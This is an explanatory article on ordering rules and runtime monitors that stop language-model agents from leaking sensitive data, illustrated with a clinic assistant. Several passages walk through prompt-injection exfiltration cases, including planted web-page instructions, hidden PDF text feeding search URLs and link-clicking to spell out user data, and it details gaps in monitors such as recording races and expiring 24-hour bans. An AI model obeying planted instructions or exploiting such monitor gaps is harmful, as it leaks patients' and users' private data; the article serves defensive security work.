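# Temporal Ordering Rules for Language Model Agents That Handle Sensitive Data

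## What is an ordering rule, and why do agents need one?

An ordering rule limits what an AI agent may do next based on what it has already done. "Send nothing outside the clinic after reading a patient's record" is an ordering rule, and so is "open no record until the patient has proved who they are". Both let the agent send email and open records, but only in certain orders, so whoever enforces them has to know the agent's past actions as well as the one it is about to take. Computer security has had such rules since at least the 1980s. They matter again because companies now let language models act on private data with little supervision, and text that a model reads can change what the model does.

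### The clinic assistant

An agent is a language model that works through a task by choosing and calling tools, which are functions in ordinary software. In the loop described in *Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a control program gives the model the user's request and the history of calls and results so far. The model responds with the next tool call or decides that the task is complete. If there is a call, the program runs it, adds the result to the history and repeats the process. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools into retrieval tools, which collect information, and execution tools, which change something.

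Suppose a medical clinic runs an assistant with four tools. `search_web` sends a query to a search engine and returns text from the pages it finds. `read_record` opens a patient's file. `ask_approval` sends a question to a staff member and returns the reply. `send_email` sends a message to any address.

A tool call is a request to one of these functions, together with its arguments and result, and the trace is the ordered record of these calls. Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, check whether the trace would still obey the rules with a new call added at the end. A session is the stretch of activity whose history can be used when applying a rule. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, define it as a finite sequence of events, along with facts carried forward (who the caller is, where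 a document came from) and running counts. If the clinic starts a new session for every patient, reading one patient's record doesn't restrict the emails the assistant can write about the next. That is safe only if the model also starts again with an empty context.

### An attack made of permitted calls

A nurse asks an agent to check the current advice on blood thinners and dental work, and whether it affects the patient due at three. The agent calls `search_web`, and one of the results is a page written by an attacker. Most of the page is plausible medical text, but near the bottom the attacker asks AI assistants to email the patient's summary to a certain address so that a "guidance service" can confirm the dose. The agent calls `read_record`, which the task required anyway, then calls `send_email` and sends the record to the attacker. It then answers the nurse's question correctly, and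 nobody notices the email.

In prompt injection, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads. The programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term, took it from SQL injection, an older attack on databases that also exploits the mixing of trusted and untrusted text (*The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, 2025). Everything a model receives ends up in one sequence of tokens (fragments of text), and models cannot reliably distinguish the operator's instructions from a stranger's based on where they came from.

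Each call is unremarkable on its own, because the assistant is allowed to search the web, open that record and send email. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, explain why checking single calls misses the harm. A transfer of money is dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion is dangerous because nobody approved it. The access-control software that companies already run misses such harms by design. It checks whether a given user may perform a given action on a given resource, and it decides each request independently of the others, as Tallam (2026) points out in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*.

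Sinha, Pamulapati and Khawaja, in *Innocent until combined*, staged nearly the same attack for the software company Databricks. Their customer support agent had one tool for reading tickets, one for reading internal documents and one for sending email. In a ticket, they planted a request to email the quarter's revenue figures to an outside address, disguised as a routine note about contract renewals. The agent read the document and sent the figures. When the same agent ran under a policy that tracked what the session had accessed, the policy allowed both reads but blocked the email. The agent still replied to a harmless ticket about a password reset. This is a vendor's demonstration with one attack and one harmless ticket, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how often it works.

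A single-call check that lets the clinic's agent email only a fixed list of addresses would work against the planted page, but the right recipient often depends on what the agent finds during the task. For instance, a referral letter may have to go to a specialist whose address is in the record. Tiffany and colleagues give the example of a request to refund whoever sent the user money last week. Until the agent has read the transaction history, no rule about the payment alone can specify the correct account or amount.

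The harm can also happen without an attacker. Tiffany and colleagues cite a browsing agent that got a "not found" message, collected the site owner's contact details and sent unsolicited emails. A clinic assistant that pastes one patient's results into another patient's letter has also accidentally leaked a record.

Email is the most obvious form of egress, which is any action that can carry data out of the trusted system. A web search also qualifies, because the query itself is sent outside the system. Willison, in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, records a case from September 2025 in which Abi Raghuram hid white text on the white background of a PDF. The text directed an agent in the note-taking product Notion to join client names and revenue figures into one string, build a web address containing it and pass that address to the search tool. In a case from July 2026, Anthropic had restricted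 the page-fetching tool in its Claude chat product so that the model could not visit an address it had constructed itself. The model could still follow links on pages it had already fetched, so Ayush Paul built a site with a link for every letter and a message asking the assistant to spell out the user's name by clicking. He obtained the user's name, home city and employer before Anthropic fixed the flaw.

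For the clinic, `search_web` brings in untrusted text and can also send patient data out, so removing `send_email` would not make the assistant safe.

### Three forms of rule

The secrecy rule forbids egress after the agent has read something secret. In Tallam's similar wording, an agent that has read confidential content may lose the right to transmit anything outside for the rest of the session, although the same transmission would be fine in isolation. Reading the record is the trigger, the earlier event that activates the prohibition. The rule applies regardless of why the agent wants to send the email, so it covers honest mistakes as well as attacks.

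The integrity rule has the same shape with a different trigger: no consequential action after the agent has read untrusted text. Its source is a principle in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025), which holds that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must have no way to set off an action with harmful side effects. The ordering rule is blunter than the principle. A monitor that sees only the order of calls cannot tell whether the web page caused the email or merely came before it, so it has to block both. (Following the influence itself takes labels that spread with the data, known as taint.)

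A precondition rule has the opposite form, "X only after Y". For example, an agent may not access records before authentication or issue a refund before approval. Kamath and colleagues take an example from τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks whose policy requires the agent to confirm the customer's identity before doing anything else. In one test, a customer gave an order number and asked to return a camera. The agent, supervised by a guard model called DynaGuard, immediately looked up the order and disclosed its details to someone it had not identified. The rule that Kamath and colleagues wrote for this case requires that an earlier identity check succeeded, that the order exists, and that the identified customer owns it. The clinic's rule must be just as specific, because approval to open one patient's file should not allow the agent to open the next patient's.

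Secrecy and integrity rules increasingly restrict what an agent may do as a session goes on, while precondition rules allow more. An attacker therefore benefits from hiding the event that would trigger a secrecy or integrity rule, for example by reaching patient data through a tool that nobody listed as secret. To get past a precondition rule, the attacker would instead forge the permission.

The table applies one rule of each form to short traces from the clinic. The secrecy rule forbids calling `send_email` or `search_web` after `read_record`. The integrity rule forbids calling `send_email` after `search_web`. The precondition rule forbids calling `read_record` until `ask_approval` has returned a yes for that patient.

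| Trace | Secrecy rule | Integrity rule | Precondition rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `search_web`, `send_email` | kept | broken | kept |
| `ask_approval`, `read_record`, `send_email` | broken | kept | kept |
| `read_record`, `search_web` | broken | kept | broken |
| `search_web`, `ask_approval`, `read_record`, `send_email` | broken | broken | kept |

The last row is the attack with an approval step added. The precondition rule doesn't stop it, because the nurse wanted the record opened and would have approved. The integrity rule blocks the top row even though that row could be a harmless request, such as a receptionist asking the agent to look up a pharmacy's opening hours and send them to a patient.

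### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Most developers met these ideas in a looser form, as Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. An agent with all three is vulnerable to data theft, and Willison advises people who assemble their own tools to avoid the combination.

Taken literally, that advice restricts which capabilities an agent has, regardless of the order in which it uses them. It would rule out the clinic assistant, because `search_web` and `read_record` together supply all three capabilities. Sinha and colleagues turn the advice into an ordering rule that lets the agent keep every tool but blocks egress once the session has touched both private data and untrusted content, in either order. This is a secrecy rule with an extra condition, which makes it more permissive than the plain version.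 An assistant that has read a record but nothing untrusted may still write to the patient. For the same reason, the rule doesn't block the letter with the wrong patient's results in it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more than theft. It lists three properties: [A] processing untrustworthy inputs, [B] having access to sensitive systems or private data, and [C] changing state or communicating externally. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these in a session until research finds a reliable way to detect and refuse prompt injection. An agent that needs all three should run only with supervision, such as human approval. Meta also allows an agent to change configuration during a session. For example, it may browse the open internet first, then gain access to internal systems through a one-way switch that disables its communication, which is in effect a secrecy rule.

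The words "changes state" add part of the integrity rule. Willison (2025), in *Prompt injection*, welcomed the addition but objected that Meta's diagram labelled the combination of untrusted input and state change "safe", when that combination can do harm without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that are not sensitive. Meta changed the label to "lower risk". Suppose a planted page leads the clinic assistant to email every patient saying that the clinic has closed. The secrecy rule allows the emails because no record leaks, but the integrity rule blocks them. The Rule of Two blocks them only if someone has classed the clinic's mailbox as a sensitive system, which on Ayzenberg's reading they should.

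Human approval is a less reliable fallback than it seems. Meta warns that users may confirm requests without looking, and Willison reports an Anthropic experiment that measured how often testers refused a dangerous one. In sessions with 1,053 paid testers, the experimenters replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it.

### The Chinese Wall

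The idea that reading should limit what a person may do later long predates language models. In *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), Brewer and Nash set out a rule for market analysts whose firm advises competing companies. An analyst may start with any company's files, but the system then refuses her the files of that company's competitors. After reading Oil Company A's files, for example, she may still read Bank A's but not Oil Company B's. The system keeps a table of who has read what. A second rule bars her from writing to one company's files while she can read another company's undisguised data, because a colleague who is barred from that data might read what she wrote. This is close to the secrecy rule for agents. Brewer and Nash also argued that Bell-LaPadula, the leading military model of the day, could not express their policy, because it judged access by clearances and classifications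 and kept no record of what a person had already opened. The Brewer-Nash model is still in the textbooks, although *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024) had to tighten its definitions to prove the original theorems.

### Telling, training and blocking

Once a clinic has settled on its rule, it still has to get the agent to follow it. The easiest way is to write the rule into the model's instructions, but the model may not follow them. Kamath and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5, a leading model of 2025, a shop's policy that refunds go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. When a customer insisted on PayPal, the model tried to send the money there. The instruction can also disappear. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) describes a maintenance agent told not to delete release files until a check has succeeded. With no attacker involved, the software that manages the model's limited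 context drops this instruction or replaces it with a weaker summary as logs and comments pile up. The model then decides what to do without the original instruction.

Training changes the model itself by rewarding it for keeping rules or for ignoring planted instructions. OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, wrote in October 2025 that the company had trained its browser agent this way, but he still called prompt injection an unsolved problem. Results have improved a good deal since. Willison reports a July 2026 test in which an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, made 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in Anthropic's coding agent, and all of them failed. The agent was running in a mode that also blocks actions it judges harmful, so we can't tell from the result how much was due to training and how much to blocking. The test also measured resistance to planted text, and an agent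 can break an ordering rule without encountering any.

Blocking, or hard enforcement, leaves the model unchanged and puts a program called a monitor between the model and its tools. The monitor reads the trace and refuses any call that the rule forbids. *Agenra* (2026) states the aim as stopping calls that violate the policy "even when the agent deliberately proposes them", and Tiffany and colleagues likewise assume an attacker who can make the agent propose any call. The guarantee then depends on the monitor and the text of the rule rather than on the model's good behaviour. The monitor has to sit where nobody can bypass or alter it, and it cannot enforce a requirement that is missing from the rule. If the clinic forgets to list `search_web` as egress, the monitor will allow a search query that contains the patient's record.

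## How is "never X after Y" stated so that a machine can check it?

The rule "send nothing outside after reading a record" doesn't specify whether a single call that both reads and sends breaks it, whether the ban ever ends, or whether reading one patient's record blocks a letter about another. Whoever writes the rule in temporal logic has to settle these questions, because a formula is either true or false of a given trace. Linear temporal logic on finite traces, or LTLf, suits agents because their sessions end. Computer scientists first used linear temporal logic to specify concurrent programs, which may run forever. *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (De Giacomo and Vardi, 2013) defines what the same formulas mean on sequences that end.

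### The operators

Each tool call takes up one position in the trace, and at each position some basic facts are true or false. The clinic's secrecy rule needs two of them. The fact `read` is true when the call is `read_record`, and `send` is true when the call is egress, meaning `send_email` or `search_web`. Formulas combine such facts with "not", "or" and an arrow for "if … then", and then add operators that look along the trace:

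| Formula | Name | Holds at a position if |
|---|---|---|
| G a | always | a is true there and at every later position |
| F a | eventually | a is true there or at some later position |
| a U b | until | b is true there or later, and a is true at every position from here up to that one |
| O a | once | a is true there or was true earlier |
| a S b | since | b is true there or was true earlier, and a has been true at every position after that |

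All five include the present position. A trace satisfies a formula if the formula holds at the first position. De Giacomo and Vardi's logic has only forward-looking operators. *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024) defines the backward-looking ones, with "once" as an abbreviation built from "since", and *From Sound Workflow Nets to LTLf Declarative Specifications by Casting Three Spells* (2025) uses both kinds in one language, which the clinic will need.

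The precondition rule, "open no record until a staff member approves", can't be written as just (not read) U approve, because "until" requires the approval to happen at some point. A session in which a receptionist only asks for a pharmacy's opening hours would then break the rule. In a rule about refunds, Xiao and colleagues solve this by also accepting sessions in which the restricted action never happens. For the clinic, that gives ((not read) U approve) or (G not read). With "once" the same rule is shorter: G(read → O approve).

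### Forwards and backwards

The secrecy rule can look forward from the reading:

G(read → G not send)

Whenever the agent reads a record, it sends nothing from then on. Or it can look back from the sending:

G(send → not O read)

The agent may send something only if it has read no record up to that point. Both formulas fail exactly when a trace has a `read` at some position and a `send` at the same position or a later one, so they agree on every finite trace. A single tool call that opens a record and forwards it violates both.

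A small change to the formula can break this agreement. If someone wants the ban to start one call later, they might write G(read → X G not send), where X means "at the next position". But De Giacomo and Vardi's X also requires a next position to exist, so a session that ends with a reading would break the rule even if the agent sent nothing. Replacing X with its weak form, "not X not", fixes this because the weak form is always true at the last position.

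The two formulas give the same result on a finished trace, but they place the violation at different steps. If the agent reads at step 3 and emails at step 5, the forward formula's inner condition fails at step 3 because of the later email, so nobody could have evaluated it at step 3. The backward formula's condition fails at step 5 and depends only on what has already happened. Hublet, Basin and Krstić, in *Real-time Policy Enforcement with Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (2022), call such conditions future-free, meaning that later events cannot change their truth. A monitor can therefore evaluate the condition when the agent proposes the email, before anything leaves the clinic. The monitor needs to store only one bit, because "O read" is true now if this call is a reading or if "O read" was true one call ago.

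A monitor can also use the forward formula if software first compiles it into a state machine. In the worst case, the machine's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of a forward formula but singly exponentially with that of a backward one, according to *Solving MDPs with LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Temporal Objectives* (2025). The two styles can express the same properties, but translating between them takes a lot of computation, so *Pure-past Linear Temporal and Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces* (2020) concludes that people who want the benefit of the backward form should write rules in it directly. The difference doesn't matter for a rule as short as the clinic's. It could matter for a long policy, although Xiao and colleagues avoid building the whole machine by simplifying the formula after each event.

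In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) apply the backward style to agents, using a guardrail whose rules contain "previous", "once" and "since". They wrote it in Lean, a language for programs and machine-checked proofs, and proved that the checker returns "true" exactly when the recorded history satisfies the formula's mathematical definition. In their customer-service tests with five Qwen models of up to 27 billion parameters, the guardrail stopped 1,702 calls. Of these, 411 lacked a required earlier event, usually because the agent acted before identifying the customer or looking at the order. Two rules stricter than the benchmark's own policy were the only reason for blocking 164 of the 411. The proof shows that the checker evaluates formulas correctly, but a formula may still not match what the clinic meant.

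### The rule as a machine with three states

The secrecy rule compiles into an automaton, a machine that is in one of a few states and moves between them as events arrive. It starts in *clean*, and a read moves it to *triggered*. A send then moves it to *violated*, which it never leaves. A call that both reads and sends moves it directly from *clean* to *violated*. Every other call leaves the state unchanged.

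Here is the machine on a trace of five events:

| Step | Call | `read` | `send` | O read | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `search_web` | no | yes | no | clean |
| 2 | `ask_approval` | no | no | no | clean |
| 3 | `read_record` | yes | no | yes | triggered |
| 4 | `ask_approval` | no | no | yes | triggered |
| 5 | `send_email` | no | yes | yes | violated |

The search at step 1 is egress, but the agent has no patient data yet, so the machine stays clean. The same search at step 4 would have broken the rule. The approval at step 4 has no effect because the formula has no exception for approvals.

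Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) describes nearly the same machine for programs that must not send messages after reading a file. His machine has two states. Where the clinic's machine moves to *violated*, Schneider's has no transition, so the monitor stops the program.

If the clinic does want an approval to let the agent send after reading, the "since" operator (S) can express the rule: G(send → (not O read) or ((not read) S approve)). The agent may send if it has read nothing, or if it has read nothing since the last approval. This rule allows step 5, but it also allows every further email until the agent reads again, which the clinic may not have intended.

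It is easy to get the order wrong in such an exception. Xiao and colleagues list a rule that an agent that has read untrusted content needs a new confirmation before it sends anything, but their printed formula includes only the sending and the confirmation. A confirmation given before the agent read the untrusted content would therefore satisfy the formula, and an agent that had read nothing untrusted would still need one.

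Ordering rules can also be written as regular expressions, the patterns programmers use to search text. The clinic's rule becomes "any number of calls that are not readings, then any number of calls that are not sends". Tiffany and colleagues use this style in their policy language, in which the policy's author describes the permitted sequences and software rejects any call that could not belong to one of them. De Giacomo and Vardi show that regular expressions can express everything LTLf can and more. For example, a regular expression can require that a trace have an even number of events. The ordering rules here don't need the extra power, so the choice depends mostly on which notation a clinic's staff can review without mistakes.

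### Safety and liveness

After step 5 in the table, nothing the agent does can make the trace comply with the clinic's rule, so the rule is a safety property. In Schneider's definition, any trace that breaks a safety property has a finite opening stretch after which every continuation breaks it too. The violation therefore occurs at a specific step, and a monitor can look for it.

"Every reading is eventually logged", or G(read → F log), is by contrast a liveness property, which *Runtime Enforcement With Partial Control* (2015) defines as one where any finite run can be extended into a valid run. If a reading has not been logged yet, a later call may still log it, so a monitor never reaches a step at which it can declare the rule broken. *AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) addresses this problem for an agent that must eventually cite each search it makes. Its software checks most rules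 before each call runs, but it checks "eventually" rules only after the session is over, when the answer is definite but it is too late to prevent a violation.

Finite traces also change the meaning of some familiar formulas. On an infinite trace, G F log means that log entries keep occurring forever. De Giacomo and Vardi point out that on a finite trace it means only that the last event is a log entry. An agent could therefore comply while skipping every log entry except the final one.

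### What a monitor that can only halt a run can enforce

Schneider asked which policies a mechanism can enforce if it can only watch a program's steps and stop the program before a forbidden one. Such a mechanism has information about the program's past steps and the proposed step, but not about what the program will do later or might have done instead.

From this he derived three conditions. First, the policy has to accept or reject each run on its own, since the monitor has access to only one run. Second, if the policy rejects a partial run, it also has to reject every extension of it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor can't rely on later steps to correct a bad partial run. Third, the policy has to reject a bad run after finitely many steps. A policy that meets all three conditions is a safety property, so a halting monitor cannot exactly enforce any other kind of policy.

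The clinic's secrecy rule meets these conditions. The logging rule fails the second condition, because a run that ends just after a reading breaks the rule, but adding a log entry to that run makes it comply. To guarantee that every reading is logged, a halting monitor would have to forbid readings.

Schneider gives the example of a shop that takes payment before providing a service. Once a customer has paid, a monitor can block the seller from doing anything except serving that customer, but it cannot make the seller act. Likewise, the clinic can turn its logging requirement into a safety rule, "after a reading, the next call must be a log entry", and have a monitor refuse every other call. An agent that makes no more calls after a reading still obeys the rule, even though the reading is never logged.

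Not every safety property is enforceable either. "Log every reading within ten minutes" is a safety property because any violation happens at a definite moment, but a monitor can't prevent the violation by halting the agent, since time keeps passing. If the clinic replaces ten minutes with ten calls, a monitor can enforce the limit by refusing further calls. Hublet and colleagues also consider events that a monitor can observe but not suppress. In their example, a building's software can keep a door closed but cannot stop people from knocking. Similarly, the clinic's monitor cannot stop email from arriving. Their enforcer may also cause some events itself. If the clinic's monitor could do this, it could write the log entry in the same step as the reading.

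A monitor for agents would usually refuse a call and let the agent try something else instead of ending the session. Schneider found that allowing this does not enlarge the set of enforceable policies. He also showed that several monitors running together enforce all their policies at once, so the clinic can keep its secrecy, integrity and precondition rules as three small machines, each of which a person can read. Enforcing a stricter rule also enforces any looser rule that it implies, but it blocks acceptable runs. At the extreme, a monitor that permits nothing enforces every safety rule the clinic could write.

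### Adding the patient and the clock

The plain rule blocks all egress for the rest of the session after one reading. A clinic may want something narrower: no email about patient p within 24 hours of reading p's record. LTLf cannot express this for an open-ended list of patients, because its basic facts carry no data. Metric first-order temporal logic adds what is missing. Facts take arguments, as in read(p), formulas can begin with "for all p", and operators carry time limits. The rule becomes:

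G for all p (send(p) → not O[0,24] read(p))

Here send(p) means an email about patient p, and O[0,24] read(p) is true if the agent read p's record within the past 24 hours, according to the trace's timestamps. The table shows the verdict on each call in one trace under the plain rule, a version that binds the patient but sets no time limit, and the full formula.

| Time | Call | Plain rule | Patient bound | Patient and 24 hours |
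|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | `read_record`, Adams | kept | kept | kept |
| Monday 10:00 | `send_email` about Baker | broken | kept | kept |
| Monday 11:00 | `send_email` about Adams | broken | broken | broken |
| Tuesday 10:00 | `send_email` about Adams | broken | broken | kept |

The letter about Baker goes out once the rule applies to each patient separately, and Tuesday's letter about Adams goes out because 25 hours have passed. The monitor now needs a little more than one bit of memory. It must store the time of the latest reading for each patient, which it can discard after 24 hours. If the clinic starts a new session for every patient and discards the old history, the monitor can't enforce the time limit.

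Adding a clock strengthens the case for the backward form, because the forward version, "after reading p, send nothing about p for 24 hours", cannot be settled until a day after the reading. Hublet and colleagues prove that no program can decide, for every formula of the kind they study, whether a monitor can enforce it. But they also prove that every enforceable formula has an equivalent in which each violation either includes an event the monitor can suppress or lacks one it can cause. The clinic's formula meets this condition because every violation includes a proposed email, which the monitor can refuse.

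A permission can also expire. Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that allows an export only if consent was given within the past 24 hours, and checked it with MonPoly, an existing monitoring program for this logic. MonPoly accepted an export made 12 hours after consent, rejected an identical one at 48 hours, and accepted a third made after consent was renewed. They had to write the logs themselves because none of the three agent-security benchmarks they examined records timestamps. Their result shows that the logic can express such rules, but doesn't provide evidence of how often they would matter in a working clinic.

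Binding data is more clearly useful in another of their examples. In two banking runs, an agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. One payment goes to a known supplier and the other to an account that appears only in an attacker's email. The order of calls is the same in both runs, so only a rule that refers to the payee can distinguish them.

For the clinic, binding also lets some leaks through. Suppose the Monday letter to Baker contains Adams's test results, pasted in by mistake. The plain rule would have stopped it. The bound rule allows it, because the monitor treats the letter as being about Baker, and the agent has not read Baker's record. The formula is correct, but send(p) is hard to determine because `send_email` takes an address and some text and has no field for a patient. Someone has to decide how the monitor works out p, and the easiest way is to look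 up whose address it is. That also lets through the attack from the planted web page, because the attacker's address belongs to no patient, so no p makes send(p) true and the rule never applies.

A careful rule author would treat an email with no identifiable patient as an email about every patient. Similarly, Sankar and colleagues' checker reports an error and denies the call if data that a rule needs is missing or malformed. Otherwise, a missing value could count as "false", and a "not" in front of it would make the condition true and allow the call.

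### What no rule over a single trace can express

Searching the letter for Adams's results would catch a pasted copy, but an agent can reveal a result without copying any of it. Imagine three clinic assistants that each read a patient's test result and then send an appointment letter. The first always offers Tuesday, and the second always offers Wednesday. The third offers Tuesday if the test was positive and Wednesday if it was negative, so anyone who knows this pattern can infer the result from the letter.

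The leaky assistant offers Tuesday after a positive test and Wednesday after a negative one. An assistant that always offers Tuesday produces the same trace when the test is positive, and one that always offers Wednesday produces the same trace when it is negative. A rule that is checked against one trace at a time, and accepts everything these two harmless assistants do, must therefore accept everything the leaky one does. Adding data or timing to the formula doesn't help, because the traces are identical. Detecting the leak requires comparing what the assistant did with what it would have done had the result been different.

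The leaky assistant violates non-interference, which *Verifying Hyperliveness* (2020) describes as the condition that changing only the secret input cannot change the output. Non-interference belongs to a wider class of requirements that Clarkson and Schneider named "hyperproperties" in *Hyperproperties* (2009). Later logics express many of these requirements by quantifying over runs. In this case, the formula requires any two runs with the same public inputs to produce the same emails. Ordinary monitors cannot check such a formula. Finkbeiner, Hahn and colleagues built monitors that can in *Monitoring Hyperproperties* (2018), but these compare several runs, and the clinic's monitor has only the run in progress.

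A monitor can instead enforce a stricter rule, under which the agent sends nothing at all after a reading. No letter can then depend on what the record contained, as long as the rule lists every way to read and every way to send. Schneider observed that all monitors advertised as preventing information flow rely on substituting a stricter rule. At the clinic, this rule also blocks the Tuesday and Wednesday assistants, whose letters reveal nothing.

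## What goes wrong when the rule is written for a real system?

The formula G(send → not O read) doesn't specify whether a read occurs when the agent requests the record or when the record comes back. It also depends on a complete list of the tools that read and the tools that send. Whoever installs the rule has to settle both points. Dogwood, an open-source policy language that Amazon Web Services (AWS) released in August 2026, is a useful example because AWS documents these choices closely and because some of its own published examples get them wrong.

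### Permits, events and operators

Dogwood extends Cedar, an earlier AWS policy language. Cedar evaluates each request independently of earlier ones, as InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* explains, so it can restrict an action but not a sequence. A Dogwood rule can also depend on the agent's earlier calls. In AgentCore, AWS's hosted service for agents, the monitor is a gateway between the agent and its tools that applies the rules.

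Every rule starts with `permit` or `forbid` and specifies the actor, the action and the resource. The gateway refuses calls by default and allows one only if at least one `permit` rule applies and no `forbid` rule does.

The history consists of events. AWS's *Authoring temporal policies* lists three kinds for each tool. A `request` event carries the call's arguments. A `response` event appears when the tool returns successfully, and carries both the arguments and the output. An `error` event appears when a rule refuses the call or the tool fails.

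Conditions on this history use a few operators. `formerly within 1h` is the "once" operator limited to the past hour. `since within 1h` is the "since" operator, but its starting event, such as an approval, must have happened within the past hour. `count` gives the number of matching events in the window, and `sum` adds up one of their fields, such as the amount of money.

The clinic's secrecy rule looks like this:

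```
forbid (
    principal,
    action in [
        AgentCore::Action::"Clinic___send_email",
        AgentCore::Action::"Clinic___search_web"
    ],
    resource == AgentCore::Gateway::"<clinic gateway>"
)
when temporal {
    formerly within 24h
        AgentCore::Action::"Clinic___read_record"::request{
            eventResource: resource
        }
};
```

AWS requires the `eventResource` line in every such condition. It limits the match to events at the same gateway. The clinic also needs a plain `permit` for each of its four tools, since otherwise the gateway would refuse them by default. With those in place, the gateway decides as follows:

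| Calls in the session | Decision on the last call |
|---|---|
| `search_web`, `send_email` | allow |
| `read_record`, `send_email` | deny |
| `read_record`, `search_web` | deny |
| `read_record`, `ask_approval`, `send_email` | deny |
| `read_record`, then `send_email` 25 hours later | allow |

The last row is probably not what the clinic wanted.

### Three transfers of $2,000

Agents often issue several calls without waiting for results. InfoQ describes an AWS example in which a rule caps an agent's total transfers at $5,000. The agent requests three transfers of $2,000 each, and all three requests arrive before any transfer settles. The table shows the running total when the gateway checks each request, for a rule that sums responses and for a rule that sums requests.

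| Transfer | Sum of responses | Decision | Sum of requests | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $2,000 | $0 | allow | $2,000 | allow |
| Second $2,000 | $0 | allow | $4,000 | allow |
| Third $2,000 | $0 | allow | $6,000 | deny |

The rule that totals requests includes the transfer being checked, so the third transfer exceeds the cap. The rule that totals responses differs by a single word, but it allows $6,000 to leave the account. Making the transfers one at a time wouldn't fix the response rule. Completed transfers would total $4,000 when the third request arrived, and the gateway would allow it unless the rule's author had added the pending amount to the total.

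The clinic's secrecy rule matches `request` because a rule that looks for `response` could miss a leak. AWS warns that the gateway records a response "shortly after the call completes", so an agent that receives a record and immediately emails it might get the email through before the response is recorded. A failed read also leaves no `response`, even if the tool's error message includes the patient's name. An email issued in parallel with `read_record` doesn't pose the same danger, because the agent wrote it before seeing the file and so it can't contain the record.

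The precondition rule needs the opposite choice. The agent should open a record only after a staff member has said yes, and only the `response` to `ask_approval` contains the answer. If the gateway is slow to record that response, it wrongly refuses the agent's request, but this error is safe because the record stays closed and the agent can try again.

AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* offers the rule of thumb that rate limits and caps are usually about attempts, while prerequisites and ordering rules are about outcomes. This works for "X only after Y" but is bad advice for "never X after Y", where it leads to the gap described above.

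It is also unclear whether a refused call counts as an attempt. According to the reference documentation, the gateway records a `request` event "for each authorized request" and an `error` event for a refused one. According to the guide to natural-language authoring, refused calls also count as requests. Suppose that after the third transfer fails, the agent asks to send $500. If refused calls don't count, the total is $4,500 and the transfer goes through. If they do, the total is $6,500 and the agent can't make another transfer until the window passes. In the clinic, the second reading would mean that a refused attempt to open a record blocks all email for a day, even though the agent saw nothing. A clinic should test the system to find out which reading applies.

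### Conditions that match the call itself

The history that a condition searches includes the call the gateway is checking. Suppose the clinic wants to block egress after the agent has read untrusted text. `search_web` both returns untrusted text and counts as egress. If the rule forbids `search_web` whenever the history contains a `search_web` request, the first search matches its own event, so the gateway refuses it and every later search.

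AWS gives the same warning about a cool-down rule meant to leave a minute between transfers. It recommends matching `response`, since a call that the gateway is still evaluating has no response yet. With that change, the clinic's first search would go through and later ones would be blocked.

This remedy brings back the concurrency problem. AWS publishes a pattern for single-use approvals, which permits a transfer if no transfer has completed since the last approval. The pattern counts only completed transfers because otherwise each transfer would cancel its own approval. But if the agent sends two transfers together, neither has completed when the gateway checks them, so both should pass on one approval, as in the $5,000 example. In the clinic, one "yes" from a nurse could open several patients' records at once. If the patient in the approval had to match the patient in the reading, one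 approval could at most allow repeated readings of the same file.

It is easy to make a similar but smaller mistake with counting rules. Because `count` includes the current call, a rule that forbids transfers when the count is "more than three" allows three of them, and a rule that forbids them when the count is "at least three" allows two.

### "Never" lasts 24 hours

AWS's *Temporal policies* requires every condition to have a time window of at most 24 hours. The clinic therefore can't write "send nothing after reading a record", only "send nothing within 24 hours of reading a record". This weakens a `forbid`, because the agent can gain a permission by waiting for the window to expire. An expiring window is harmless in a `permit`, where the agent only loses a permission until it meets the condition again.

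Most sessions with a clinic assistant will end within minutes, but AWS describes assistants that wait until the next morning for an approval. If an assistant reads a record at nine on Monday and resumes at ten on Tuesday, the record's text may still be in its context while the gateway no longer takes into account that the assistant read it.

Adding or updating a temporal rule can lift the ban sooner, because AgentCore then ends the open sessions and the agent has to continue in a new one with an empty history. The caller can also start a new session at any time, since it supplies the session ID. The rule doesn't require the clinic to clear the model's context when the session changes.

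The window is a design choice of AgentCore's and not something every rule language imposes. Invariant Guardrails, an open-source checker from the company Invariant Labs, describes forbidden patterns in the trace:

```
raise "Email after reading a record" if:
    (a: ToolCall) -> (b: ToolCall)
    a is tool:read_record
    b is tool:send_email
```

The arrow means that call `b` comes somewhere after call `a`, with no time limit. For the clinic's rule, this is shorter and closer to the English, and people who have never seen temporal logic can probably read it. (Agent-C, the system Kamath and colleagues built, has its own rule language.) However, the pattern only covers the trace that the checker receives. It also still has to name the right tools, and this one omits `search_web`.

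### The tool nobody listed

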